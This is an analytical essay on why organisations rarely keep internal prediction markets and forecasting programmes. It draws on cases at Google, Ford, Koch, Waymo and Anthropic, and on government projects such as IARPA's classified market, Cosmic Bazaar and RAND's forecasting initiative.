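Suppose five analysts privately put the chance of a serious accident at 20% to 40%, but all know that their director believes it is 5%. If the director rewards analysts who agree with him, each will answer about 5%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds will then all be about 5%, and the analysts' agreement will make the figure look reliable.

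Estimates of AI catastrophe fit Prendergast's assumptions better than those of the other models, which assume that everyone eventually sees the outcome. None of these economists studied AI developers. But if a developer's staff estimated the chance of human extinction, their managers could check the estimates only against each other or against their own views. Short-run questions that forecasters can score, such as whether a model will pass a test, don't have this problem.

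Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for matching another group's median, relies on a similar comparison. It keeps the two groups apart to guard against conformity, whereas employees usually know what their boss thinks.

Hanson finds Prendergast's model incomplete. It implies that a boss should hide his opinion until the employee has answered, but bosses who surround themselves with yes men usually make their opinions clear. Hanson suggests that they do this partly to show dominance and partly because they have to impress their own bosses or, if they are chief executives, investors and customers. A manager whose staff openly disagree with him looks incompetent to these people, so he discourages dissent while claiming to want it.

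Some workplaces may instead reward disagreeing with management. A reader of Hanson's post wrote that this was more fashionable where he had worked, partly because technical staff wanted to look cleverer than their bosses. He thought this was probably more common in engineering. Such staff might enjoy a prediction market, but their managers would have more reason to fear it.

### Famous experts and vague words

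Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that, in Tetlock's earlier long-running study of political experts, the more famous experts were less accurate. They think this is because audiences like simple, confident stories, and people who see everything through one big idea are good at telling them. The finding suggests that experts can become and stay famous without being accurate, so some would have a lot to lose if somebody scored their forecasts. It is only a correlation, and doesn't show that fame makes anyone's judgement worse.

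Vague language makes forecasts harder to score. An analyst who calls an attack "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whether or not it happens. Ottaviani and Sørensen's prediction that forecasts will be imprecise fits this practice well, although their model deals with numerical forecasts.

Analysts may have other reasons to express probability in words rather than numbers. Official guidelines have told American intelligence analysts to use qualitative terms, so those who do may simply be following instructions (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2015, *Behavioral Consequences of Quantifying Probability Assessments*). Defenders of vague language also argue that precise numbers could bias both the analysts who produce them and the officials who read them.

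*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals that tested the claim that precise numbers encourage rash decisions. Participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information.

The results were less favourable when participants estimated probabilities themselves. Friedman and colleagues found that giving numerical estimates made people more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. Replacing words with numbers may therefore help the people who read an institution's forecasts but expose or worsen the errors of some who make them.

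In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly improved performance, so lack of skill is a weak excuse for avoiding numerical estimates. Friedman also points out that many national security outcomes are not clear successes or failures, which makes it hard to judge whether decision-makers were too optimistic.

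Agencies could also choose clearer words for probabilities. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) created lists of probability terms based on what people take the terms to mean. Readers understood these better than the official lists used by the US National Intelligence Council, British Defence Intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An agency that only wanted to be better understood could therefore change its terms instead of using numbers.

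None of these experiments tests Hanson's theory directly, because survey participants don't risk their jobs and weren't asked to publish forecasts about their own projects. The 2017 results do weaken one respectable argument against numerical forecasts. If officials who relied on that argument still resisted numbers after learning of the results, that would be some evidence that they had other reasons.

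### When forecasts cost more than they are worth

Apart from any concern about blame, managers may ignore markets because many forecasts wouldn't change what they do. Yagudin and colleagues note that predicting sales doesn't necessarily increase them, and that a manager with a late project may take the same steps to catch up whatever the forecast.

Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being late, and a $20,000 backup plan would save the company $100,000 if the project is late. The company should buy the plan. A market forecast that moves the probability to 40% or 60% is worth nothing, because the company should buy the plan either way. If the forecast is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the company can skip the plan at 10%, which saves $20,000 and gives up an expected benefit of $10,000. That net gain of $10,000 comes only half the time, so even this much sharper forecast is worth only $5,000.

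It could easily cost more than that to produce. Yagudin and colleagues imagine 20 employees, whose time is worth $50 to $500 an hour, each spending one to four hours on a market, which comes to $1,000 to $40,000 for one question. Writing good questions also takes time, and staff may become too absorbed in betting to do their work.

The questions that attract participants often aren't the ones that managers need answered. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*, by a forecasting consultant who writes the newsletter mwstory, gives the example of North Korea. A good competition question is whether the country will test a missile of a certain range by a certain date, but an official wants to know how worried to be and what to do. A market also covers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, so officials won't learn from it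 about a danger that nobody has thought of.

He estimates that an internal forecasting project costs at least six figures, and he thinks few people enjoy forecasting. A firm with 100,000 staff needs only the hundred who are most interested, but a small firm may struggle to find enough participants. This would make internal markets a poor choice for many small organisations, even if their leaders welcomed criticism.

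The consultant also disputes the usual explanations for intelligence agencies' lack of interest, such as bureaucratic politics and ignorance. He thinks people who work in forecasting find these explanations flattering. Leaders often come to him keen to start an internal market, which is evidence against a general fear of accuracy, although leaders who feared it would be unlikely to contact him. He nearly always advises them not to start one, but he also works for the Swift Centre, which offers a different kind of forecasting.

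One of his arguments, however, supports Hanson's account. He says that tournaments reveal more about the participants than about the world, because they show who is well calibrated and who changes their mind sensibly. Some managers may not want their staff to learn this about them.

### Why firms buy statistical tools

Companies pay for software that forecasts sales, supplies and staff turnover. In the report by Yagudin and colleagues, Nuño Sempere takes this as evidence against Hanson's explanation, because managers who feared accurate forecasts in general wouldn't buy these tools. Sempere thinks prediction markets fail mainly because they take too much work, don't perform well enough and apply to too few decisions.

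A commenter on the report replied that such tools do not threaten executives, because nobody expects an executive to predict the weather and the software doesn't compare its forecasts with his. Usually only a few people see the results. A statistical model also has trouble with the most embarrassing questions, such as what would happen to sales if the company adopted the chief executive's new plan, because the model has no similar cases to learn from.

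Another commenter pointed out that some of these tools forecast project timelines and how many employees will leave, both of which managers are expected to know about. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because a manager can buy a timeline forecast, read it alone and ignore it. In the invented example above, the manager's expected blame stays at 0.21 if only she sees the forecast.

The popularity of statistical tools shows that people in institutions don't fear all accurate forecasts, though they may still fear public ones. Other observations would better distinguish between the two explanations.

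| Observation | If managers fear for their status | If forecasts are worth too little |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a manager either a private forecast or a public one, equally accurate and equally cheap | She accepts only the private one | She declines both |
| Forecasts become almost free | Managers still oppose publishing forecasts of their own projects | Use spreads |
| A company runs two equally useful markets, one on its own deadlines and one on outside events | It closes the one on its deadlines | It keeps both or closes both |

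Comparing private and public forecasts would be the most informative, because they differ in who sees the number but are equally useful for the manager's decision. Public forecasts can also help other people in the company, so if low value were the main obstacle, companies should like public forecasts at least as much as private ones.

The commenter who defended Hanson proposed a different test, which was to count how many companies let employees post comments on strategy proposals for everyone to see. If few do, the reason could be a dislike of public criticism, but it could also be a wish to keep plans secret.

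Opinions are a poor substitute for these tests. In an informal Twitter poll, the most popular explanation for the failure of company markets was that they are politically disruptive, but Hanson had shared the poll, which may have affected who voted. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the report, estimated a chance of about 25% that their list left out the main reason. He assigned most of that to the possibility that companies were wrong to give markets up.

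Forecasts' low value and the threat they pose to managers probably each explain part of why companies make little use of them, depending on the kind of question. Low value is a good explanation for why companies don't pay staff to bet on outside events, since they can often look up a market price or buy a forecast. It is less convincing for a company's own deadlines, because employees often know more about those than their superiors do, the answer arrives within months, and an early warning could save a lot of money. The threat to managers is a better explanation there, since forecasts about deadlines most threaten the person in charge.

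AI forecasters should make it easier to judge how much cost has limited the use of forecasts. One of the systems described earlier answered a question for $8, without taking up any employee's time. If companies start using such systems to forecast their own deadlines and share the results, cost was probably the main obstacle. If managers use them but keep the answers to themselves, Hanson's explanation will look stronger.

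## What happened to prediction markets inside companies

Hanson probably built the first internal prediction market, in 1990, at a software startup called Project Xanadu. According to Asterisk, its 18 participants bet on questions such as whether anyone would develop cold fusion by 1991. Yagudin and colleagues list more than 25 large organisations that have used prediction markets since, including Microsoft, Boeing and Procter & Gamble. The markets that researchers studied usually beat the companies' own forecasts, yet most companies soon stopped using them.

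### How accurate they were

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes markets inside Hewlett-Packard that predicted printer sales more accurately than the company's own methods. At Siemens, a market gave a software project no chance of finishing on time, while the company's planning tools suggested that it could still meet its deadline. Yagudin and colleagues, citing a 1998 paper by Gerhard Ortner, report that the Siemens market predicted deadlines better than other methods. Each company had only 20 to 60 traders, who bet real money that the company had partly supplied. The Siemens result comes from one project, so it can't show how often such a market would raise a false alarm.

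Intel tried a system closer to a racetrack betting pool, in which the winners share the stakes. The system's sales forecasts were more accurate than Intel's official ones 59% of the time, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*. This was a modest advantage, since two equally good forecasts would each be more accurate half the time.

The largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), examined markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company. It calls the third company "Firm X", but a 2013 draft names it as Koch Industries. Market forecasts had up to 25% lower squared error than those of the companies' experts. The 2013 draft gives separate results for each company.

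| Company | What traders forecast | Forecast used for comparison | Market's squared error divided by the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six models | Official company forecast | 0.74 |
| Google | Demand for products such as Gmail | Ranges set by an expert, often the product manager | 0.73 |
| Koch | Economic figures, in several ranges | Ranges set by an expert | 0.92 |
| Koch | Economic figures, above or below a line | Line set by an expert | 0.91 |

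Squaring the errors makes the differences look bigger than they are. A ratio of 0.74 means the typical error was about 14% smaller, and a ratio of 0.92 means it was about 4% smaller.

The experts also put in different amounts of work. At Google, an expert divided the possible outcomes into five ranges that seemed equally likely, and the researchers treated the middle of the central range as that person's forecast. Ford's specialists produced an official forecast that the company used to plan production. The market's win over them was more impressive, but the comparison covered only 78 forecasts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The best combination of the two Ford forecasts gave the specialists a weight of 0.38 and the market 0.67, so the company had good reason to keep both.

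### Optimism about their own projects

Google's traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google, especially the chance that projects would finish on time. After allowing for other biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that those prices were about 24 percentage points too high, so a project priced at 70% to finish on time was more likely to be late.

At Google, people working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet optimistically. Experienced software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new recruits were optimistic too, and that the bias grew on days when the company's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike, so their bets contained less information than the same number of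 independent bets.

The bias had largely disappeared by September 2007, two and a half years after Google's market opened. Traders with experience and good records bet against it, while unsuccessful traders were more likely to stop trading. A company that closes its market after a short trial may therefore see only the market's least accurate forecasts.

Ford's market on new car features was much less accurate. Staff bet on whether each feature would win enough support in a focus group, and prices were about 11 percentage points too high on average. Features that divided the traders apparently never won enough support. After about two weeks, Ford began paying traders according to the market's closing price instead of the focus groups' answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether accuracy improved.

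Ford nevertheless announced in 2011 that it had decided against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier because of trading in this market. If traders were still too optimistic, low prices were a fairly safe reason to reject a feature, but high prices would have been a poor reason to build one.

Much of this evidence comes from people close to the markets. Cowgill helped found Google's market, and Zitzewitz spent part of 2008 at the company as a visiting scientist. They also chose companies with some of the largest markets they knew of, and those markets may have been better run than most.

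### Accurate markets that closed

The economist Alex Tabarrok welcomed the study in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson replied that whether the markets worked depended on what "worked" meant, because the companies had discontinued them. The Google market in the study had closed four years before the paper came out, but Koch's, which opened in March 2008, was still running when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote their draft in September 2013.

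Koch's market differed from Google's in ways that may have helped keep it open. A senior manager in strategic planning started it and invited 58 people with relevant expertise, and 57 took part. They averaged 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford. Almost all the questions concerned outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, so a low price rarely embarrassed a colleague. The manager also wanted to teach people to think in probabilities, a benefit that didn't depend on anyone using the forecasts.

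In the draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz also mention four unnamed companies where senior managers shut down or restricted an internal market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known failure. These cases are the most direct evidence for Hanson's theory that managers resist forecasts that could expose them to blame. But outsiders can't check them, and nobody has counted the markets that forecast trouble and stayed open.

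Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest other possible motives. Managers may already have known about the problem and not wanted to discourage their staff. A price showing that a major project was about to fail could also have been inside information, forcing the company to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early.

### Prophit, 2005 to 2011

Cowgill and several colleagues launched Prophit for Google's employees in April 2005, using the one day a week that the company let engineers spend on their own projects. About 20% of employees placed bets over the next three years. Prices appeared on the internal website's home page, and the markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. A third of the markets were for fun, such as one on the quality of the latest Star Wars film.

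Google spent $10,000 on prizes each quarter and awarded them by raffle. Traders received tickets in proportion to the play money they held, so wild bets earned no extra reward.

Managers seem to have acted on a market price at least once. Google had missed its goal of hiring a certain senior executive six quarters in a row, and traders expected it to miss again. At a company meeting, an executive joked about the forecast, then said that managers had looked into the problem and changed the kind of candidate they wanted. Google made the hire that quarter.

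After six failures, managers might have done this without a market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to measure such effects by randomly choosing which goals would have a market, but they calculated that even Google had too few suitable goals for them to detect a realistic effect. The evidence that internal markets improve forecasts is therefore much better than the evidence that they improve results.

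Prophit's team always meant it to become a public product. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the US and the rules varied by state, so Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly asked the CFTC to legalise prediction markets. In March 2010, Cowgill and a colleague went to Washington to lobby for the proposal. By then the financial crisis had turned politicians against looser financial rules, and in July Congress passed a law that tightened them.

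At Google, Cowgill found it hard to get engineers for a product that could not launch. Most of the founding team had left or moved to other work, and the last markets paid out in mid-2011. The law had never prevented Google from running Prophit for its own staff, but it removed the main reason to invest in Prophit. Cowgill later wrote to the group that they should have treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

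### A forecast that Waymo wanted to restrict

Dan Schwarz, a Google engineer, wanted to build a successor to Prophit, designed from the start to inform decisions. Cowgill and two other Prophit veterans had reservations, so Schwarz took a job at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, and found a use for the idea there.

Waymo's engineers disagreed about which projects would most reduce collisions, and managers set priorities by what they expected each project to achieve. The data was scattered among teams that had different access rights and defined their measures differently. Schwarz built a prototype market on his team's safety measures and showed the forecasts to every senior manager who would meet him.

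One vice-president told Schwarz that the forecasts would help divisions communicate about safety, but added that this conflicted with his own division's goal of restricting such information. Schwarz found no manager willing to support the project.

The vice-president had reason to want secrecy beyond avoiding embarrassment, because Waymo had become more protective of information after it sued Uber in 2017, alleging that a former engineer had stolen its technology. Prophit had worked partly because all Google employees could see the figures they were betting on, and a market can't draw on the knowledge of employees who aren't allowed to see its questions.

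### Gleangen and the data centres

Schwarz returned to Google and relaunched his market as Gleangen in April 2020, just after the pandemic had closed the company's offices. Employees bet on when offices would reopen and when vaccines would arrive. Several times, prices implied a high probability of a new company policy long before Google adopted it. By late 2022, about 15,000 people had placed a bet, roughly 8% of the workforce, and more than 1,000 traded each month.

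This took a lot of work. In 18 months, Schwarz wrote, traded in and resolved more than 1,000 markets on Google's main businesses, or about 13 a week, on top of his ordinary job. He once spent a whole weekend putting up flyers in company bathrooms. Google still officially let engineers spend a day a week on their own projects, but none of his three managers in this period approved it for him. He began working on Gleangen full-time only in early 2022.

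He ran trials for many divisions. Most managers were supportive, but few would commit staff or money. His most revealing attempt involved the forecasts Google uses to buy computers, power and land for its data centres. If the forecasts are too high, the company can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and if they are too low, its main products can run short of computing capacity.

Most of the supply-chain managers accepted that Gleangen would make these forecasts more accurate, but accuracy wasn't their top priority. Hundreds of people used or helped produce the forecasts, and the company rewarded managers for making the process transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems. The managers had little to gain from a more accurate forecast. The process also helped decide which parts of Google would get scarce computing capacity, and a market might have disrupted those arrangements.

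Better forecasts could have been worth a great deal to Google, but the managers who would have had to change the process would have seen little of the benefit. That explains this case better than fear of blame or low value does. To win the managers over, Schwarz would have needed to meet their other needs as well or persuade their superiors to reward accuracy.

### The language-model contest

By early 2022 Schwarz was convinced that developing language models was the most important challenge Google faced. He met the leaders of the teams behind LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and together they planned a forecasting contest with prizes. It covered technical milestones and the use of language models in Google's products. Employees bet, for example, on whether Google would build these models into Gmail by spring 2023 and how many parameters the next LaMDA would have. (Parameters are the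 numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's top executives rushed to respond to its success. According to Schwarz, most employees who worked on language models or had used LaMDA were much less surprised. Google had people with relevant knowledge and a market that paid them for forecasts, but the market hadn't prepared the company's executives for ChatGPT's success.

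Schwarz concluded that the contest had asked the wrong questions. Executives would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would add language models to Outlook and how many parameters OpenAI's next GPT model would have. He argues that companies will find it much easier to forecast their competitors' progress than their own, because such forecasts don't reveal that a colleague's project is failing or require another team's confidential data.

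The drawback of internal markets is that employees know less about competitors. Google's engineers knew much more than outsiders about LaMDA, but most presumably had little inside information about OpenAI's plans. Yagudin and colleagues recommend outside forecasters for questions that need little private context. They estimate that a Metaculus tournament or a large set of questions costs $1,000 to $5,000.

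Google's engineers knew how good an unreleased chatbot already was. They could have used that knowledge to bet in a market on whether any company would release a chatbot that reached ten million users within a year. But someone would have had to think of this question before ChatGPT came out, and the market's probability might still have been too low. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 badly underestimated how quickly language models would improve on benchmarks.

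Executives might also have ignored a good forecast. Schwarz says only that many of them could conceivably have consulted Gleangen about competitors. He left Google in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release in late November, so he didn't see how they reacted.

His advice suits business strategy better than decisions about safety. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards will hold. The developer can use forecasts about competitors to judge how much time it has, but not whether the model is safe.

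### Anthropic's market

Keri Warr, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced at the Manifest forecasting conference in summer 2024 that the company had launched an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". This sounds like Cowgill's recommendation after Prophit to sell forecasts to the people making decisions instead of trying to attract as many traders as possible.

One attendee's notes, on kb.iter.ca (2024), mention internal prediction markets next to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for making increasingly capable models safe. They also warn against too much gamification and against distracting people from important work. The notes are too brief to show whether these warnings came from Anthropic's experience or a general discussion.

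Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly since then what questions its market covers, how accurate it is or whether it has affected a decision. It is also unclear whether the market still exists. Google's experience suggests likely difficulties. For example, a market on whether Anthropic's next model will cross a danger threshold would involve closely guarded test results and could embarrass the people who want to release the model.

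### Why so few lasted

Writing good questions is a serious obstacle. Even "Who will control the Senate?" needs rules for ties and independent members, as Yagudin and colleagues point out, and each rule can move the question further from what people wanted to know. Gleangen's contest had a worse problem. Its questions were clear and had definite answers, but they left out what executives most needed.

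Some useful questions do have clear answers. Yagudin and colleagues report that markets at Microsoft did well at predicting how long projects would take and how outside reviewers would rate products. An AI developer could similarly ask its staff what an outside evaluator will find when it tests the next model. In mwstory, a consultant generally advises against internal markets but makes an exception for subjects on which people have strong incentives to mislead. Staff at a company under pressure to release a model could easily have such incentives.

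Staff time is also expensive. Yagudin and colleagues roughly estimate that employees' trading on Google's earlier market cost the company $1.5 million in wages, their best guess in a range from $50,000 to $15 million. That is a lot for a market with many questions about films and petrol prices. But preventing 1% of a $200 million mistake in buying data centres would have saved $2 million, so cost alone doesn't explain why the supply-chain managers declined.

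A company could reduce the time needed with what Yagudin and colleagues call an automatic prediction market. Employees state their probabilities and a program places their bets, so they don't have to watch the price. Suppose two employees have 100 points each, and one gives a project an 80% chance of finishing on time while the other gives it 40%. The market price is the average of their forecasts weighted by points, which is 60%. If the project finishes on time, the program multiplies each person's points by their forecast divided by the price, leaving them with 133 and 67 points. The more accurate forecaster then has twice as much weight as the other on the next question.

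It is unclear how big a company needs to be to run an internal market. A reader of the report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote that Schwarz had recommended at least 10,000 employees. About one Google employee in 190 traded on Gleangen in a typical month, and at that rate a company of 2,000 would have ten or eleven traders. But Koch's market worked with 57 traders, and Hewlett-Packard's and Siemens's worked with no more than 60. Size probably matters much less if managers choose the participants and encourage them to trade.

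Secrecy is harder to overcome, especially for an AI developer. Google kept its most confidential projects off Prophit, along with figures that could move its share price, such as advertising revenue. Leaks could be more tempting now that employees can bet on public exchanges. *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege a Google engineer made such bets using confidential search data. A company could admit only people who already have access to the information, much as Ford and Koch restricted their markets to staff with relevant expertise. This would protect secrets, but senior managers would no longer hear from the rest of the company through the market.

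The evidence on morale is weaker. Yagudin and colleagues worry that people who bet against a project will hope it fails, and that employees will see the prizes as rewards for favourites. These concerns are reasonable but mostly hypothetical. Thousands of Google employees voluntarily joined Prophit and Gleangen, which suggests that many enjoyed betting, but it doesn't show how managers felt about bets on their projects.

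Many markets ended when the people who had championed them left. Hewlett-Packard's use of its market seems to have ended with its academic collaboration, and Prophit faded as its founders moved on. Markets that ended this way probably often had other problems too, because managers who relied on the forecasts would have had reason to find someone else to run the market. Gleangen gives this view some support, since it became a staffed part of Google's behavioural economics team before Schwarz left, and the team was still working on it in August 2024.

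Schwarz is the main source for what happened at Waymo and with Gleangen. He has an interest in how people interpret it, because he built Gleangen and now runs FutureSearch, which sells forecasts. He mostly blames his own failure to understand what managers needed. This is candid, but it also implies that someone who understood them better could make the idea work. The managers who turned him down might say that they understood the offer and had better uses for their staff.

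## What governments did with forecasting tournaments and markets

Governments have started many forecasting programmes but kept few of them. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 that American agencies began between 1994 and 2021, 11 of which had ended by 2022. This count makes the record look worse than it was, because many of the programmes were research projects that were never likely to last more than a few years. The oldest surviving programme, the CIA's Political Instability Task Force, mostly uses statistics on past crises instead of pooled judgements. Companies have also been more willing to buy statistical tools than to let their staff bet.

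Four projects that pooled people's judgements show how differently governments have gone about it.

| Project | Sponsor or host | Forecasters | Intended readers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market, 2003 | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Traders | American defence and intelligence officials | The Pentagon cancelled it before trading began |
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market, from 2010 | IARPA | Government staff and contractors with top-secret clearance | Intelligence analysts and the officials they brief | Probably closed around 2020 |
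| Cosmic Bazaar, from 2020 | British government | Officials from Britain and allied countries | British intelligence analysts | Active in late 2021, later state unclear |
| Foretell, then INFER, then the RAND Forecasting Initiative | Georgetown University, the University of Maryland, then RAND | Mostly members of the public | American officials and policy researchers | Ended, probably in 2026 |

### The market that senators stopped

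After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies wanted better ways to combine what they knew. DARPA funded the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. It would have let traders bet on political and military events in the Middle East. In July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan publicly condemned it as a way to bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

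Nobody had traded yet, so the episode provides no evidence about how accurate the market would have been or whether officials would have read its prices. It also only weakly supports Hanson's theory that managers resist forecasts that might expose their mistakes, because the senators objected to people profiting from deaths and could have raised the same objection to a market that embarrassed no officials.

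The episode shows that officials who approve such a project have more to lose than to gain. If the market had worked, few voters would have heard of it, but one tasteless contract put it in the news. A public market on AI-enabled attacks would carry the same political risk today. A forecasting platform with no money at stake avoids most of that risk because nobody can use it to profit from a disaster.

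### Secret information against public volunteers

IARPA's market ran on a classified network, and participation was voluntary. It was meant to help people in different agencies quickly agree on a probability. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) tested whether the market's forecasts were more accurate than those in the reports intelligence analysts were already writing.

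The researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by analysts and posted the same questions on the market. The reports described likelihood in words, so the researchers asked experienced analysts who didn't use the market to turn the words into probabilities. This let them judge the reports as analysts normally write them, whereas most earlier comparisons had asked experts for numbers. They concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports.

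Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell*. The reports' probabilities came from five analysts, who had first stated their personal views. Someone who already doubts an event will happen may well read "likely" as a weaker claim than the author intended.

The score of a forecast made in words can depend heavily on the number a reader assigns to it. Under the standards that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, "likely" means anything from 55% to 80%. If the event happens, a reader who took "likely" to mean 80% would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.04, while one who took it to mean 55% would give it 0.20, which is five times as bad.

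The study is therefore better evidence about the wording of reports than about the judgment of analysts. An official who reads "likely" has to guess what probability it means, as the five analysts did, so a market estimate of 75% gives her more information. But the analyst who wrote the report may have been able to give an equally good estimate. If so, the agency could get much of the benefit by asking its analysts for numbers, without running a market.

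Forecasters without access to classified information also seem to have outperformed the classified market. Ciocca and colleagues cite Tetlock's claim that his Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's public tournament, beat that market by 25% to 30%. Tetlock led the winning team, so an independent figure would be more convincing. If he is right, careful selection, training and pooling improved accuracy on those questions more than classified information did. That is plausible for elections and treaties, which journalists cover heavily, but less so for a hidden weapons programme or an unreleased AI model.

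One official told Ciocca and colleagues that there had been "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified version. Ciocca and colleagues think markets encourage this by rewarding well-timed trades as well as accurate beliefs, and they recommend that agencies ask forecasters for probabilities directly. The experiments with team polls support that advice, though the polls' advantage depended on giving more weight to forecasters with better track records.

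The classified market's exact closing date is unclear, and Ciocca and colleagues don't give one. In autumn 2021 Morgan Muir, the deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the American intelligence agencies, would launch a new forecasting platform.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain's government opened a forecasting tournament in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies made forecasts on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, how far Arctic sea ice would shrink and how far COVID rates would fall.

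In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. The total had reached 19,000 by November 2021. Forecasters enter probabilities anonymously, and the site ranks them by accuracy but offers no prizes. Ciocca and colleagues call the level of participation "amazing".

The average is less impressive, at about eight forecasts per person in the first year. Participation is also weak evidence that anyone uses the results, as Google's internal markets showed. Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for America but give no accuracy score for it and no example of a decision it changed.

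A forecast about Taiwan could easily matter to a defence minister, and the public would be unlikely to hear about it. Some supporters of prediction markets suspect that the questions are too bland to matter, but this is only a guess.

Cosmic Bazaar could also be useful even if ministers don't read its forecasts, because its rankings show which officials are good at estimating probabilities. An agency could give those officials harder questions or ask them to check colleagues' reports. IARPA's tournament found its superforecasters in much the same way. Anonymity probably encourages junior staff to disagree with their superiors, but the government can't find its best forecasters unless someone can link names to scores.

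The choice of questions may have helped Cosmic Bazaar avoid the resistance that internal company markets met. Like the questions in Koch's market, most of The Economist's examples are about outside events that don't reflect on a colleague's work. The COVID question is an exception, since a forecast of rising cases could look like criticism of government policy.

In trials with ministries, the Czech nonprofit České priority worked with officials to choose questions and then asked forecasters to answer them. This makes it more likely that someone wants the answers, although an official may be curious about a forecast without intending to change a plan because of it.

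### AI questions, from Foretell to RAND

The American project most relevant to AI began as Foretell, a public platform at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its successor, INFER, opened in February 2022 under a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security, with the National Intelligence Council as its government sponsor. INFER was meant to be the first of three platforms, and the other two would have served civilian agencies, the defence department and the intelligence agencies.

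INFER's first topics were AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change. RAND, the policy research organisation that later took over INFER, describes a set of AI questions about which countries would lead in research, chips, software and skilled staff. The answers could help an official decide whether to restrict exports or fund more research, but a safety regulator could not use them to judge whether a particular model was dangerous.

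RAND's *About INFER* lists three intended uses: early warning of threats, assessment of risks to government programmes, and decisions about where to spend money. The third would have been the easiest to verify, because someone could record a department's planned budget, show officials the forecast and see whether the budget changed.

RAND took over the platform in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People in 66 countries made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year (RAND, 2024). The initiative selected 50 "Pro Forecasters" for their track records, and as a group they were consistently more accurate than the crowd. One of them, Lennart Heim, was also working at RAND on the computing power needed for advanced AI. His record shows that someone can both know about AI and forecast well, but one example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

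The best-documented use of crowd forecasts on AI concerned lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. RAND researchers were studying how American export controls affected China's efforts to build its own machines. They asked the crowd for forecasts and compared them with those of RAND's analysts. A researcher on the project said the results would "help inform proposed policy actions" on American leadership in AI.

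For that forecast to change a decision, RAND's analysts had to find it useful, include it in their advice and persuade an official to choose differently. RAND's review also describes intended uses for several other projects, including one on security crises and China's AI technology for an unnamed part of the US government, but it names no decision that a forecast changed.

Forecasts on China's chip industry are also hard to turn into advice about export controls. Suppose the crowd gives China a 20% chance of mass-producing an advanced machine by 2030. An official considering tighter controls needs to know the chance if she tightens them and the chance if she doesn't, but the 20% figure combines the two. Even conditional forecasts could mislead her, as in the earlier example of an AI pause, if the crowd expects tighter controls only when China is making fast progress.

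RAND (2025) still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading source of pooled forecasts on policy. The initiative has since closed, and RAND has turned the site into a read-only archive without giving a date or reason for the closure. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, an interview with Heim, mentions that he worked there until December 2025 and describes plans to recruit and train forecasters, so the closure probably came in 2026.

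The archive covers seven seasons, in which 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, 298 of which have scores. It ranks forecasters against one another, so the rankings don't measure how accurate the crowd was. But it also records how the crowd's forecast on each scored question changed over time, so researchers could calculate the accuracy of the forecasts about AI.

### What officials said they wanted

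Ciocca and colleagues interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts, including current and former senior officials, about what would make them use a forecasting platform. Most wanted forecasts expressed as percentages, and one suggested rounding to the nearest 5% to avoid exaggerating the method's precision. Officials also wanted to know who had made the forecasts, what evidence they had used and what might make the event less likely.

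RAND's archive suggests that explanations alone aren't enough to keep a forecasting platform open. Forecasters wrote 183,752 of them, about nine for every ten forecasts. But an official with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting can't read hundreds of explanations, and the platform may have lacked the short summary she needed.

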